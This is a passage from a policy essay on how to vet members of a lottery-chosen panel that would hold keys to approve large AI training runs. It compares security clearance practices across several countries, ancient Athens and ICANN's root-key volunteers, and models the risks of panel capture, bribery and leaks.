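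A case from August 2026 may show what happens when the government does give a reason specific to the person. The Pentagon withdrew the clearance of Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary under Biden and has strongly criticised the administration's conduct of the war with Iran. It alleged that Kendall had shared classified information about Air Force One with a media outlet, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Kendall said he would sue, with Zaid as his lawyer. The allegation may be true, and a leak is a good reason to withdraw a clearance. But if the allegation is a pretext, that will be very hard to prove in court because of *Lee*.

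Rejected candidates may still be able to go to court if they can show a pattern of discrimination. Ali quoted Judge David Tatel, who wrote in 2017 that courts could hear a claim that the government had a policy or practice of treating Muslims or naturalised citizens differently in clearance decisions. That was one judge's separate opinion, and the government now argues the opposite. If his view became law, published figures on refusals would be much more useful, because a group of rejected candidates could use them to show a court a pattern that none of them could show alone.

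### A Polish president's adviser

Polish courts have more power over clearances, but a recent dispute shows that their rulings do not always settle who can see classified documents. In 2024 the military counterintelligence service, which answers to the government, withdrew the clearance of Sławomir Cenckiewicz, a historian aligned with the opposition. An administrative court in Warsaw annulled the withdrawal in June 2025, and the government's side appealed. That August the new president, Karol Nawrocki, who had won with the opposition's support, appointed Cenckiewicz to head the National Security Bureau, which advises the president on defence.

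More than a year after the original withdrawal of his clearance, the government was still refusing to share classified information with Cenckiewicz, the president's senior security adviser. The government maintained that he could not see it until the appeal was over, while the president's side said that the court had already restored his access.

The service may have had sound reasons, and it acted before anyone knew that Cenckiewicz would get this post. Still, its action gave the government some control over the staff of a president it opposed. Cenckiewicz had a head of state to defend him and kept his job throughout. A keyholder without clearance would still have her key but could not read the classified papers, and a ministry could argue that she was not informed enough to vote.

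### What a file is worth

A service with a full file on a member might be able to control her without removing her, by threatening to reveal what the file contains. Vetting officers look for anything a blackmailer could use, so a thorough file lists those things. American rules, for example, require officials to consider a candidate's "potential for coercion", and the candidate has to answer questions about her finances, drug use and health.

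Such questions make people safer from one kind of blackmail, and this is the usual defence of them. Once a woman has told the government about her affair, a foreign agent cannot threaten to tell the government. But the agent can still threaten to tell her husband, and so can anyone in the security service who has read the file.

Security services in democracies have used private information to put pressure on people. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The FBI got this material from surveillance, not vetting, but a clearance file can contain the same kind of secrets, and people supply many of them themselves when they are vetted.

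In the same model, suppose that the service refuses nobody, 30% of citizens are compliant, and its files give it enough leverage to control the votes of 30% of the rest. Each seat then has a 51% chance (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) of going to someone who will vote as the government wants. The chance of at least nine such members is 8.3%, twice what it would be if the service instead refused half of the non-compliant candidates. Counting refusals would not reveal this influence.

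Blackmail is much riskier for the service than a refusal, though. It would have to approach two or three members on an average panel, and any of them could go to a judge or a newspaper. The exposure of the Furre investigation brought down the head of Norway's security police. The service might avoid saying anything explicit, but a member who knew what was in her file could work out the danger and might vote cautiously, even if nobody in the service had ever thought of using the file against her.

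Hackers can also steal the files. In 2015 the US government announced that hackers, widely thought to be working for China, had stolen background check records on 21.5 million people. If a panel's members had never filled in the forms, there would have been no forms of theirs to steal. The risk lasts as long as the service keeps the file, which was 70 years in Croatia's plan for judges.

### Most decisions are routine

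Someone who works in vetting could reasonably find all this insulting. Clearance officers handle thousands of cases about debts, drinking and foreign relatives, and most of the people concerned are of no political interest. Egan's case was like that. Slovakia's security agency apparently never withdrew a clearance from a Special Court judge. The American withdrawals since 2025 are also weaker evidence against vetting officers than they seem, because in Zaid's case, at least, the president gave the order, not the officers.

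The defence is probably right about the clearance of a panel's first members. Honest officers who were slightly too wary of activists would skew the panel only mildly, and the nine-vote rule works well despite a mild skew. Packing the panel would take many unjustified refusals, and many officers would have to carry them out and keep quiet about them.

Thousands of fair decisions about ordinary naval employees are less persuasive as evidence about withdrawals, because a government has no reason to interfere in those cases. It might treat a keyholder differently if it needed her vote, and the vetting officers' integrity might not protect her. When the president ordered agencies to withdraw Zaid's clearance, they did so without any of their usual procedure, and he waited about ten months to get it back.

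## Who other than the security service could do the checking?

In Zaid's case, one branch of government ordered the withdrawal, carried it out and then argued that no court could review it. A law on lay keyholders could split those powers. Vetting involves four jobs: setting the criteria, collecting information about a candidate, deciding whether she passes, and hearing her appeal if she does not. A security service could do one without the rest.

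### Which jobs give control over the panel

If a legislature writes a precise list of disqualifying facts before the draw, it gains little control over who serves, because it does not yet know whom the lottery will pick. It could still exclude a whole group, such as dual citizens, but it would have to do so in public. If the list is vague, whoever applies it gains control over who serves.

Collecting information gives an investigator more control than it seems to. She can look more closely into one candidate's life than another's and choose what to write down. She can also withhold what she knows about a candidate the service likes, such as one of its paid informants.

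An appeal body has less control than the other three, because it can only undo refusals. Nobody appeals against a clearance that the service should have refused, and a successful appeal may come too late to matter.

The decider has the final say on refusals and does not have to be especially brave to make a difference. In the earlier model, 30% of citizens were compliant, and a service that refused 80% of the others had a 44% chance of getting at least nine compliant members out of twelve. That chance would fall if an independent decider had to confirm each refusal and rejected some of them.

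| Refusals the decider rejects | Non-compliant candidates finally refused | Chance of nine or more compliant members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 44% |
| 10% | 72% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 20% | 0.55% |

A decider would remove most of the danger by rejecting half of the service's refusals, but would leave much of it by nearly always deferring to the service. Deference is the more likely failure. Norway's civil clearance authority, for example, rarely reverses a refusal when it reconsiders one.

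### Athens let anyone object

Athens examined its officials in public, in a procedure called *dokimasia*, after the lottery had picked them and before they took office. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a description of the city's government from Aristotle's school in the 320s BC, lists the questions put to the nine archons, who were among the most senior officials. Each man had to name his parents and grandfathers and say where his family's shrines and tombs were. The examiners also asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on military campaigns. He brought witnesses to confirm his answers.

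Any citizen could then come forward to accuse the candidate. The candidate replied, and the examiners voted. For most officials, the examiners were a court of several hundred citizens who were also chosen by lottery. The archons had to pass both the Council of 500 and a court. New members of the council faced the outgoing council and could appeal to a court if it rejected them. At one time, a single juror cast a token vote if nobody made an accusation. The Athenians later required every juror to vote, in case a bad candidate had bought off his accusers.

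Athens kept no file on the candidates, and nobody tested their expertise. The law set the standard questions, any citizen could supply information, and other citizens decided. The city had to examine more than a thousand officials a year, so most examinations must have been brief.

The procedure became more political after 404 BC, when a Spartan-backed oligarchy known as the Thirty seized power and killed perhaps 1,500 people. Democracy returned in 403 with an amnesty that barred most prosecutions for what people had done under the Thirty. Because the examination was not a prosecution, an accuser could still use it to bring up a candidate's past.

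The speechwriter Lysias, whose brother the Thirty had killed, wrote speeches for several of these disputes. One was for Mantitheus, whom the lottery had picked for the council. His accuser said he had served in the Thirty's cavalry and pointed to his name on a list. Mantitheus answered that he had been abroad for most of that time, and that the list left out men who admitted serving and included others who had been away. He said a more reliable record, which listed the cavalrymen who had to repay their equipment grants, omitted him. Nobody knows whether he won, but he could see and challenge the evidence against him, which many people who lose a security clearance cannot do.

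In 382 BC, more than 20 years after the oligarchy of the Thirty fell, an Athenian court rejected Leodamas, who had been chosen by lot as chief archon. His reserve, Evandros, was then accused over his own conduct under the oligarchy. According to Lysias's speech against Evandros, the politician who had accused Leodamas was now defending him. Evandros passed the check. Anyone who knows the reserve's identity can get that person into office by having the first choice rejected, so a keyholder panel should draw each replacement only after a refusal is final.

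Public accusation would cause other problems for a modern panel. Bribers would learn whom to approach, classified evidence could not be handled, and a hostile majority could use the process against an unpopular minority. But public accusation does let people outside the security service supply information. A panel could keep that advantage by letting the public send evidence to a court in confidence.

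### Sweden filters what the security police pass on

*Endringer i sikkerhetsloven (organisering av klareringsmyndigheten)* (2026), a bill from Norway's justice ministry, compares how neighbouring countries divide the work. In Sweden, the security police, Säpo, search the registers, but the employer normally decides whether to trust the candidate with a particular job. The candidate has no right of appeal. Finland separates the two tasks more strictly. Its security police may report what they found but may not give an opinion on whether the person is suitable, and an administrative court hears appeals.

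In Sweden, a separate body, the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection, decides whether the security service, Säpo, may give its findings to the employer. The commission's chair must have been a judge or have similar legal experience, and the parties in parliament propose its ordinary members. It approves the release of an item only if the item could matter to the assessment of that particular person for that particular job. The person being checked generally gets a chance to comment first, unless secrecy rules prevent it.

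An older version of this filter failed a carpenter called Torsten Leander, who lost a temporary job at a naval museum in 1979 after the national police board released information from its secret register. Any of the members of parliament on the board could have vetoed the release, but none did. Leander could not find out what the entry said. In 1987 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him, partly because it considered those members a real safeguard. In 1997 he learned that the file was mostly about left-wing activities in his youth. The government admitted that there had been no good reason to treat him as a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor.

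The present commission is more independent of the police than that board was. It can keep gossip and irrelevant convictions from whoever makes the decision, which would be useful for a keyholder panel. But like the members of parliament in Leander's case, it works from what the police have recorded, so it can't release favourable facts that they didn't record.

Sweden may change the system. Regeringen's *En ny ordning för personalsäkerhet* (2025) sets up an inquiry whose questions include whether the country should introduce formal clearances. The inquiry is due to report in June 2027.

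### Norway merges its clearance authorities

Norway had more than 60 clearance authorities in 2005 and has been merging them since. On 1 January 2027 a single Clearance Directorate will take over the civil authority's work, the armed forces' clearance cases and some of NSM's tasks.

Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet concedes that the merger may not speed up clearances. Stokke (2026) worries in *Flaskehalsen Norge ikke lenger har råd til* that experienced staff will leave during the move and that the queues will grow. Stokke runs a technology consultancy and has an interest in quick clearances, but several of the organisations that the ministry consulted shared this worry.

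The merger will do little for independence, because the directorate will belong to the justice ministry, which is also responsible for NSM and PST. The old law required one clearance authority for defence and another for civilian sectors. The new law lets the government designate "one or more" bodies and divide the work between them by regulation. The ministry wanted this flexibility so it could reorganise without returning to parliament. That is probably harmless for ordinary clearances, but a government that disliked a body's decisions on keyholders could move the cases to another body. A keyholder law should therefore specify which body decides.

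Several trade unions and other groups told the ministry that Norway needed an independent appeal body more than a new directorate. In May 2026 the justice committee of Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, agreed that people who fail the checks do not have a sufficient right of appeal. In its *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Endringer i sikkerhetsloven (organisering av klareringsmyndigheten)*, it unanimously recommended asking the government to secure independent appeals and give people more access to their own files.

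Independence makes staffing harder, though. When Norway considered a single clearance authority in 2005, the defence ministry hesitated, partly because it would be hard to find enough expertise for a separate appeal body. Most people who can assess clearance cases learned how by working for the authorities that decide them.

### Nameless files in Northern Ireland and blind vetting in New Zealand

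Northern Ireland tried many terrorism cases without juries from 1973, because paramilitary groups might intimidate jurors or sympathise with a defendant. As the government prepared to bring juries back, it asked Lord Carlile, who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, for advice. *In the Matter of an Application by Patrick McParland and John McParland* (Kerr, 2008) describes his proposal that court staff check the criminal records of everyone selected for jury service and give anything worrying to the judge. The judge would present it to both sides without the juror's name, and they would discuss it in court. Carlile also proposed abolishing the prosecution's power to stand a juror by.

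The government kept that power and proposed giving the extra checks to a police unit with no connection to the case. The Attorney General issued guidelines in 2007 that closely followed England's. A minister explained that complete anonymity for jurors would have had some benefits but might have made police checks harder. Parliament did hide jurors' names from the defence, and two men accused of tax fraud challenged this in court. The judges disagreed with Carlile's view that the defence would lose nothing, because a defendant who knows nothing about a juror cannot know why she might be unsuitable. But they accepted this disadvantage as necessary to protect jurors from intimidation.

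Carlile's idea would suit a panel with a short list of disqualifying facts. A judge can decide whether a bribery conviction from 2019 disqualifies "candidate 7" without knowing her name, her party or where her parents came from, and she can still answer in writing. Removing the name from a full clearance file would achieve much less. If the file describes a 46-year-old dentist who arrived from Iran in 2009 and chairs a union branch, anyone with a search engine could probably identify her.

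In New Zealand, prosecutors may ask the police for potential jurors' past convictions, and for other information from police databases, to help them decide whom to challenge. Some police officers used "blind" vetting, in which they struck names off the list without telling the prosecutor why. A prosecutor who relied on the list was challenging people for reasons he did not know. He also could not meet his duty to tell the defence about anything that created a real risk of a juror being biased against the defendant. The Court of Appeal criticised the practice in 2018, and Crown Law's *Solicitor-General's Guidelines for Jury Selection* (2021) advise prosecutors not to use it.

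An independent body could end up doing blind vetting unintentionally. If the security service sent it a list of candidates marked "suitable" or "unsuitable", the service would be deciding whom to refuse, even though the body signed the refusals. A one-word answer is safe only when the question is factual, such as whether a candidate has a particular conviction, because the candidate can disprove a false answer.

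### The volunteers who hold the internet's root key

Outsiders without government clearance already hold cryptographic credentials for the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers check that the system's answers are genuine using digital signatures, which ultimately depend on a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, normally cannot use the key unless several of these outsiders, called Trusted Community Representatives, take part, according to ICANNWiki's *Trusted Community Representative*.

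Of the 21 active representatives, 14 are cryptographic officers, who help to unlock the equipment at two sites in the United States and watch the staff use it. The other seven hold smart cards for recovering a backup after a disaster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires at least five of the seven for a recovery.

The representatives are volunteers, but they are not chosen by lottery. Anyone interested can send in a statement, according to the *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* published by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root. When a place becomes free, IANA staff look for integrity, sound judgement, some understanding of the system, and a mixture of countries and cultures. People from ICANN, its affiliate PTI, or Verisign, which helps maintain the root, cannot apply. At the first selection in 2010, the ban also covered people affiliated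 with the US Department of Commerce (IANA, *Launch TCR Selection*, 2010).

Everyone chosen must pass a background check and keep passing it to stay. Outside companies may collect the personal information, with help from ICANN's human resources department. IANA publishes each representative's name and country but no other personal details. The current 21 come from 17 countries, including China, Zimbabwe and Sri Lanka, and only three are listed under the United States. If the US government had insisted on American security clearances, which normally require citizenship, most of them could not have served.

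These volunteers are therefore decent evidence that a private firm can check keyholders well enough for a critical system to rely on them. But the volunteers do not read state secrets or judge whether a request is wise, and they mostly come from a technical community in which people know one another's reputations. A private firm could confirm a lay keyholder's identity, jobs, debts and court records, but it could not find out whether a foreign intelligence service was paying her.

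The arrangement also has a familiar weakness, because ICANN itself chooses the representatives who are supposed to reassure the world about it, arranges their checks and can retire cryptographic officers after five years. Orange County's sheriff has less power over the grand jury than ICANN has over its representatives. If a keyholder panel used a private firm, the firm should be hired by a court, not by a ministry or company that wanted the panel's approval.

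### An independent scheme

The useful parts of these arrangements fit together. For the panel of twelve, the procedure could work like this.

1. Before the draw, parliament passes a closed list of disqualifying facts. It might include recent convictions for bribery or leaking secrets, working for a foreign intelligence service, and taking money from an AI company or the country's own security service. The list has no catch-all item, and gaps in someone's history do not count.
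2. The lottery picks twelve people. Court staff search the public registers and tell the panel's organisers only whether each person is eligible.
3. The security service receives all twelve names at once and has 30 days to object. If it misses the deadline, the candidate takes her seat.
4. Three judges hear any objection. The service has to prove that a fact on the list is true. The candidate receives written reasons, and if some of the evidence is secret, a cleared lawyer examines it for her and she learns at least the gist.
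5. A higher court hears any appeal within two weeks. The lottery picks a replacement only if she loses.
6. The same rules apply if the service wants to remove her during her term, and she keeps her key until the judges have ruled.
7. The court publishes the number of objections, refusals, delays and successful appeals, broken down by group.
8. The service deletes whatever it collected about people who pass. The court keeps a sealed record of each objection until an outside inspector has reviewed it, and then destroys it.

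The burden of proof changes the outcome for many people, such as recent immigrants whose past nobody could check. Norwegian officials could refuse them for that reason, but here they would pass. The deadline would protect people like the Norwegian conscripts who lost their places because nobody had decided in time.

Deleting files early could also hide misconduct. If the service had searched one candidate's life far more thoroughly than the others', deleting the file would delete the evidence. The service should therefore keep a log of its searches, without the results, for the inspector to check.

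The scheme would miss some dangerous people whom a full clearance would catch. Suppose it caught 30% of threats, half as many as the full check in the earlier example, but wrongly refused only 0.5% of harmless people instead of 5%. Out of 10,000 citizens, it would refuse 56 instead of 511. The chance that a panel included at least one threat would be about 1.7%, compared with 1.0% after the full check and 2.4% with no check at all. These rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the scheme would trade a slightly higher risk of a leak for far fewer unjustified refusals.

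### The service still controls the information

A sceptic could say that the judges would not be independent in practice, because nearly everything they knew about a secret allegation would come from the security service. The service could rely on an anonymous source or leave out evidence that helped the candidate. The judges might also defer to its warnings, as the Hungarian court expected officials to do.

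This objection is largely right, and a higher standard of proof would not fully answer it. Letting the court's own staff search the service's systems, as Norway's intelligence overseers can, would help. They might find that the anonymous source had a grudge, or that a colleague had written a memo disagreeing with the allegation, but they would not find anything that nobody had recorded.

The law could also limit the damage by capping the number of refusals that rest on secret evidence. New Zealand has a similar rule for juries, where each side can remove only four people without giving a reason, or eight if several defendants are tried together. In the model with 30% compliant citizens, the worst case is that the service always knows who is compliant and the judges always believe it.

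| Secret refusals allowed per panel | Chance of nine or more compliant members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 0.83% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 11% |

A cap of two refusals would keep the chance below 1% and would rarely stop an honest service from refusing a real threat. If 20 in 10,000 citizens are threats, the chance of finding three or more among the first 14 people drawn is about three in a million. The cap would work less well if the lottery drew from volunteers, because a foreign state could get its agents to sign up.

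The service could also stay silent about a candidate it liked, such as one of its informants, and no appeal would reveal the connection. The law could require the service to declare any such relationship and make a false declaration a crime, though a determined service might still lie. The lottery is the better protection because the service cannot put its informants on the panel. It can only keep quiet about those who happen to be drawn, and it would need nine of them to approve a run or four to block one.

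### Somebody has to vet the vetters

The judges, court staff and lawyers in this scheme would read secret allegations, so someone could demand that they have clearances too. The security service might then regain its influence by refusing to clear an independent-minded judge.

Norway already faces a version of this problem, because the people who decide on security clearances need clearance themselves. Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet's *Høring om endring av sikkerhetsloven (organisering av klareringsmyndigheten mv.)* (2026) describes how the authorities can agree to handle cases for one another when there is a conflict of interest. Since June 2025 the regulations have made the civil authority responsible for clearing NSM's staff. But NSM hears appeals against the civil authority's decisions, so each has some power over the other and a reason to avoid offending it.

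Every country's chain of vetting ends with people who have no clearance. In Norway they are elected politicians and Supreme Court judges, and in the United States they include the president and federal judges. Athens relied on large juries, because it is hard to bribe several hundred people who have only just been chosen by lottery.

For a keyholder panel, senior judges are probably the best final checkers, because the government cannot easily dismiss them and many countries already let them see secrets without a clearance. They would read only about the few candidates to whom the service objected, and would not need to see the AI test results that the keyholders read. Their staff and the candidates' lawyers are a harder case, because they have less job security. The court could decide on their clearances itself, and the law should settle this in advance, as ODIHR recommends for any body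 that clears judges.

A government could still try to choose which judges hear the objections. Drawing three by lottery from all the senior judges would make that harder, unless the government had already filled those posts with its supporters. In that case, no independent court would protect the candidates, whatever the vetting rules were.

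## Can the job be arranged so that less checking is needed?

Even with independent judges, secret information about candidates would come from the security service. That would matter less if a bad keyholder could do little harm.

A member could do harm by voting for the wrong reasons or by leaking what she has read. Bad votes do harm only if more than one member casts them, but one member can leak on her own.

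### Bad votes and leaks

Suppose nobody checks the twelve members and each independently has a 1% chance of being a hostile agent. That is five times the share of threats assumed in the earlier example of a clearance check. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a panel includes enough hostile members to do each kind of harm. The last column shows that chance if members instead go through the full check from the earlier example, which catches 60% of threats.

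| Harm | Hostile members needed | Chance with no check | Chance after a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a misuse | 9 | 2 in 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Blocking every run | 4 | 5 in a million | 0.2 in a million |
| Leaking a secret | 1 | 11% | 5% |

The voting threshold provides nearly all the protection against bad votes, and the background check adds almost no noticeable protection. The threshold does not prevent leaks, and a bigger panel makes them more likely because the chance of having at least one hostile agent rises, reaching 21% with 24 members.

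Engineers have done a similar calculation for the internet's root key. One of them, Ólafur Guðmundsson, wrote that the roles are divided so that conspirators have less than a one-in-a-million chance of compromising the key, even if 5% of participants are dishonest (quoted in Internet Society, 2015). The voting rule cannot achieve that alone, because any three of the seven officers at a site are enough to activate the key, and with 5% dishonest, a site would have at least three dishonest officers about 0.4% of the time. The rest of the protection presumably comes from the staff, safes and locked rooms that the conspirators would also have to get past.

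### When several members turn at once

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members turn independently of one another. A foreign state trying to corrupt the panel would target more than one member. In every row of the next table, each member still has a 1% chance of turning, but in the last two rows a single campaign against the whole panel causes members to turn.

| How members turn | At least one (leak) | At least four (block) | At least nine (approve) |
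|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 5 in a million | 2 in 10<sup>16</sup> |
| A 5% chance of a campaign that turns each member with a probability of 20% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 3 in a million |
| A 2% chance of a campaign that turns each member with a probability of 50% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.15% |

The campaign in the second row makes a corrupt block about 2,000 times as likely, but it makes leaks less likely because the bad members are concentrated on a few panels.

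Most bribes and threats to keyholders would come after any background check. In June 2024, during a fraud trial in Minnesota, defendants had $120,000 in cash delivered to a juror's home in a gift bag. The juror reported it, and the court replaced her and continued the trial (MPR News, *After fraud acquittal, Feeding Our Future defendant gets 6 1/2 year sentence*, 2026). The woman who delivered the bag was sentenced to four years in prison (MPR News, *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot*, 2026). Threats can come just as suddenly. A Florida judge paused a murder trial over claims that two people had intimidated jurors in a courthouse lift (FOX 13 Tampa Bay, *Tampa murder trial paused over allegations juror intimidation in courthouse elevator*, 2026).

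People also recruit friends and relatives. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Of those who started after 1990, about two-fifths had a recruiter, and in two-fifths of those cases the recruiter was a friend or relative. Gwendolyn Myers, who never had a clearance, spent three decades transcribing State Department secrets that her husband brought home to pass to Cuba. The twelve people chosen by a lottery would start as strangers, which is better than starting as friends, but they would know each other after two years of meetings.

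A check might help somewhat here. If it excluded people who were easy to bribe or threaten, and so lowered the 20% in the second row to 15%, the chance of a corrupt block would fall from 1.0% to about 0.5%. That is a better argument for vetting than the remote chance that the lottery will pick four foreign agents. But Herbig's figures show how much a clearance leaves to other protections, since 138 of the 209 offenders held one when they began. (This is not a failure rate, because people without a clearance seldom have secrets to pass on.)

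The threshold also helps against bribery, because a briber has to approach several people and any of them may report it. If each member has a 50% chance of reporting an approach, the chance of approaching four members without a report is one in 16, and for nine it is one in 512. The panel could make reports more likely by giving members a judge to call at any hour and promising not to punish anyone for opening the door to a briber. A report should not stop the vote, because a company could then stage a bribe to delay a competitor. It is safer to replace the member who was approached, as the Minnesota court did.

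Secret voting would make bribing a member less worthwhile. Some cryptographic schemes produce one joint signature that does not reveal which nine members took part, so a buyer could not tell whether a member had voted as agreed. The drawback is that the public could not tell how she voted either.

### Which decisions need secrets?

Members would need less checking if the job gave them no secrets to leak. The volunteers who guard the internet's root key hold almost none. One of them says in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that his two duties are to watch the signing, checking seals and serial numbers as it proceeds, and to hold a physical key to one of the inner boxes. IANA publishes the PIN for the officers' smart cards, 11223344, in its policy. The security comes from keeping the cards at a guarded site and requiring three officers to be there in person. Lay keyholders could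 sign the same way, so that nobody could force a member to approve a run from home.

IANA still checks these volunteers. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2022) warns that neglecting personnel security "will jeopardize multi-person control". The warning is fair, since dividing a key among dishonest people achieves little. The policy lists ten grounds for considering rejection, including fraud in the past five years, any conviction for violence or computer crime, and a pattern of unpaid debts. The human resources department must discuss anything it finds with the person. A clerk could look up most of these things, so apart from the judgement about debts, this is closer to an eligibility check than to a security clearance.

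Many decisions about AI compute would not require secrets either.

| Decision | What members would need to know | Secrets needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Let a small cluster or a common workload run | Whether it fits a category approved in advance | No |
| Confirm that a data centre is not hiding a large run | How many chips it has and what they were doing | Rarely |
| Confirm that a run stayed within its approved size | How much computation it used | Rarely |
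| Start a run larger than any before | The safety plan and the test results of earlier models | Some, often commercial |
| Train a model for an intelligence service | Its purpose, its data and who will control it | Yes |
| Approve a run quickly because a rival state is ahead | What spies have learned about the rival | Yes |

The decisions in the first row don't need to go to the panel. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting chips run freely in clusters too small to be dangerous, and permanently approving popular models and common simulations. Whoever writes the list of approved models and simulations could include so much that the panel has nothing left to decide, so the panel should have to approve the list.

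For the second row, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which trusted software in the data centre issues a signed certificate for each piece of work, stating how much computing time it took. For example, a centre that runs 10,000 chips constantly for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If its certificates for permitted work cover 7.1 million, at most 100,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, and the remaining question is whether a forbidden run could fit into them. Anyone can check that subtraction, but members would have to trust the count of chips and the software. Inspectors could vouch for both without giving members any company's code.

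*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another method, which is to divide the chips into small groups and limit the connections between them so that the groups cannot exchange data fast enough to train one large model together. Inspectors could confirm this with cameras and visits, again without seeing any code. Better techniques for training over slow connections would make this method less effective.

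Hardware may eventually help with the fourth row too. Ansari describes protected areas inside chips that could prove that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, without revealing the model. The versions Ansari reviewed do not work across many AI chips, but a large run uses hundreds or thousands. Even with a perfect proof, the members would not know whether it was the right test, but experts could argue about that in public.

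The last two rows are the difficult ones. In those cases, a government would also have the strongest motive to exaggerate, and members would find it hardest to check what it told them.

### Limiting what members see

The simplest protection is to show members a summary instead of the original, as American courts often do with jurors. A summary can leave out the names of sources, technical details and anything else a rival would pay for.

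The main drawback is that members who see less depend more on whoever writes the summaries. A misleading summary reaches all twelve members at the same time, so it can lead nine honest members to sign for a bad run. A ministry that controlled the summaries could therefore meet the threshold without bribing anybody.

A judge could check the summaries against the originals without reading everything. If a file has 40 documents and the ministry has summarised four of them misleadingly, a judge who compares ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of them. Random comparisons would not reveal a document that the ministry had left off the list, so hiding a document should be a crime, and the approval should be cancelled if a hidden document is discovered.

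Members could read the more sensitive papers in a guarded room, without phones and without taking notes home. This would prevent a good deal of carelessness, which is probably a bigger danger than espionage. Members could still reveal what they remembered. Among Herbig's 62 offenders without a current clearance, ten relied on remembering secrets they had once been allowed to see. The guards would know which papers each member asked for, so they should work for the panel or a court, not for the ministry.

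Short service gives a briber less time, but it spreads the secrets among more people. Suppose that ten requests arrive in two years, each with its own secret file. A standing panel has an 11% chance of including a hostile member, who could leak all ten. With a new panel for each request, 120 people see a file, and the chance that at least one file leaks rises to 70%, though more than three files would rarely leak. On average, about 1.1 files leak either way. New panels are better if the aim is to avoid losing all ten files and one leak is tolerable, but their members would have less experience and would rely more on the staff.

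Criminal penalties would deter a member who was tempted by money, but not a careless one or a foreign agent who could flee the country. They might also discourage honest people picked in the lottery from serving. The bigger problem is that the government usually decides whom to prosecute, and it could open a leak investigation into a member who had just voted no. The law could require a judge's permission for such an investigation, and it should allow members to report wrongdoing to a judge.

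A duty to declare interests is cheap and would expose many ordinary conflicts, such as shares in an AI company, but it works badly against someone with a reason to lie. Herbig describes Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a top secret clearance who was passing secrets to his Chinese lover. He had to report his foreign contacts, and he changed her name to a man's on the forms.

Declarations can also be used against members after an unpopular vote. CBS News' *Lindsay Clancy's attorney requests investigation into holdout juror* reports that defence lawyers in a criminal case asked the judge to question a lone holdout juror about his alleged phone use during deliberations and his answers on a jury questionnaire. The request may have been justified, but a ministry that was one signature short would have a strong motive to search four members' forms for mistakes. Requiring the ministry to raise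 any objections before the first vote, except those about deliberate lies, would reduce that temptation.

### A few members who read everything

A mixed panel would let a few cleared members read the originals while the others relied on what those readers could lawfully tell them. If three of the twelve members are readers and approval still takes nine signatures, at least six signatures must come from people who have not seen the originals. The readers also cannot block a run by themselves, because the other nine members are enough to approve it.

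Having only three readers would reduce leaks considerably. If each person has the same 1% chance of being a hostile agent, three unchecked readers would include at least one 3.0% of the time, compared with 5% for twelve members who have all passed the full check. If the three readers passed it too, the figure would fall to 1.3%.

The obvious objection is that the readers would lead the other keyholders. A bus driver who has seen two pages may not want to contradict someone who has seen two hundred, and the reader can always say that the real reason for their view is secret.

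Vetting only the readers could make the panel easier to capture than vetting everyone. In the earlier filter model, the security service had a 44% chance of packing the panel if it refused four in five non-compliant candidates, which took about 15 refusals. If it vetted only three readers in the same way, it would have a 76% chance of getting at least two compliant ones, after about four refusals. If the other members always followed the majority of the readers, the government would get its way more often and attract less attention.

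The panel could avoid much of this by giving the readers a narrower job. Each reader would separately report whether the summary was fair, rather than recommend a vote, and an objection from any one of them would send the file to a judge. The government would then need all three to stay silent. Even the strong filter would produce three compliant readers only 32% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a lottery without a filter. A hostile reader could raise false alarms to cause delay, so the judge would have to rule within days.

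The security service doesn't have to clear the readers, either. If the court-run scheme described earlier checked them instead, and caught 30% of threats, the chance of a hostile reader would be about 2.1%. That is slightly worse than the 1.3% chance with the full check, but the service would have much less influence over who read the file.
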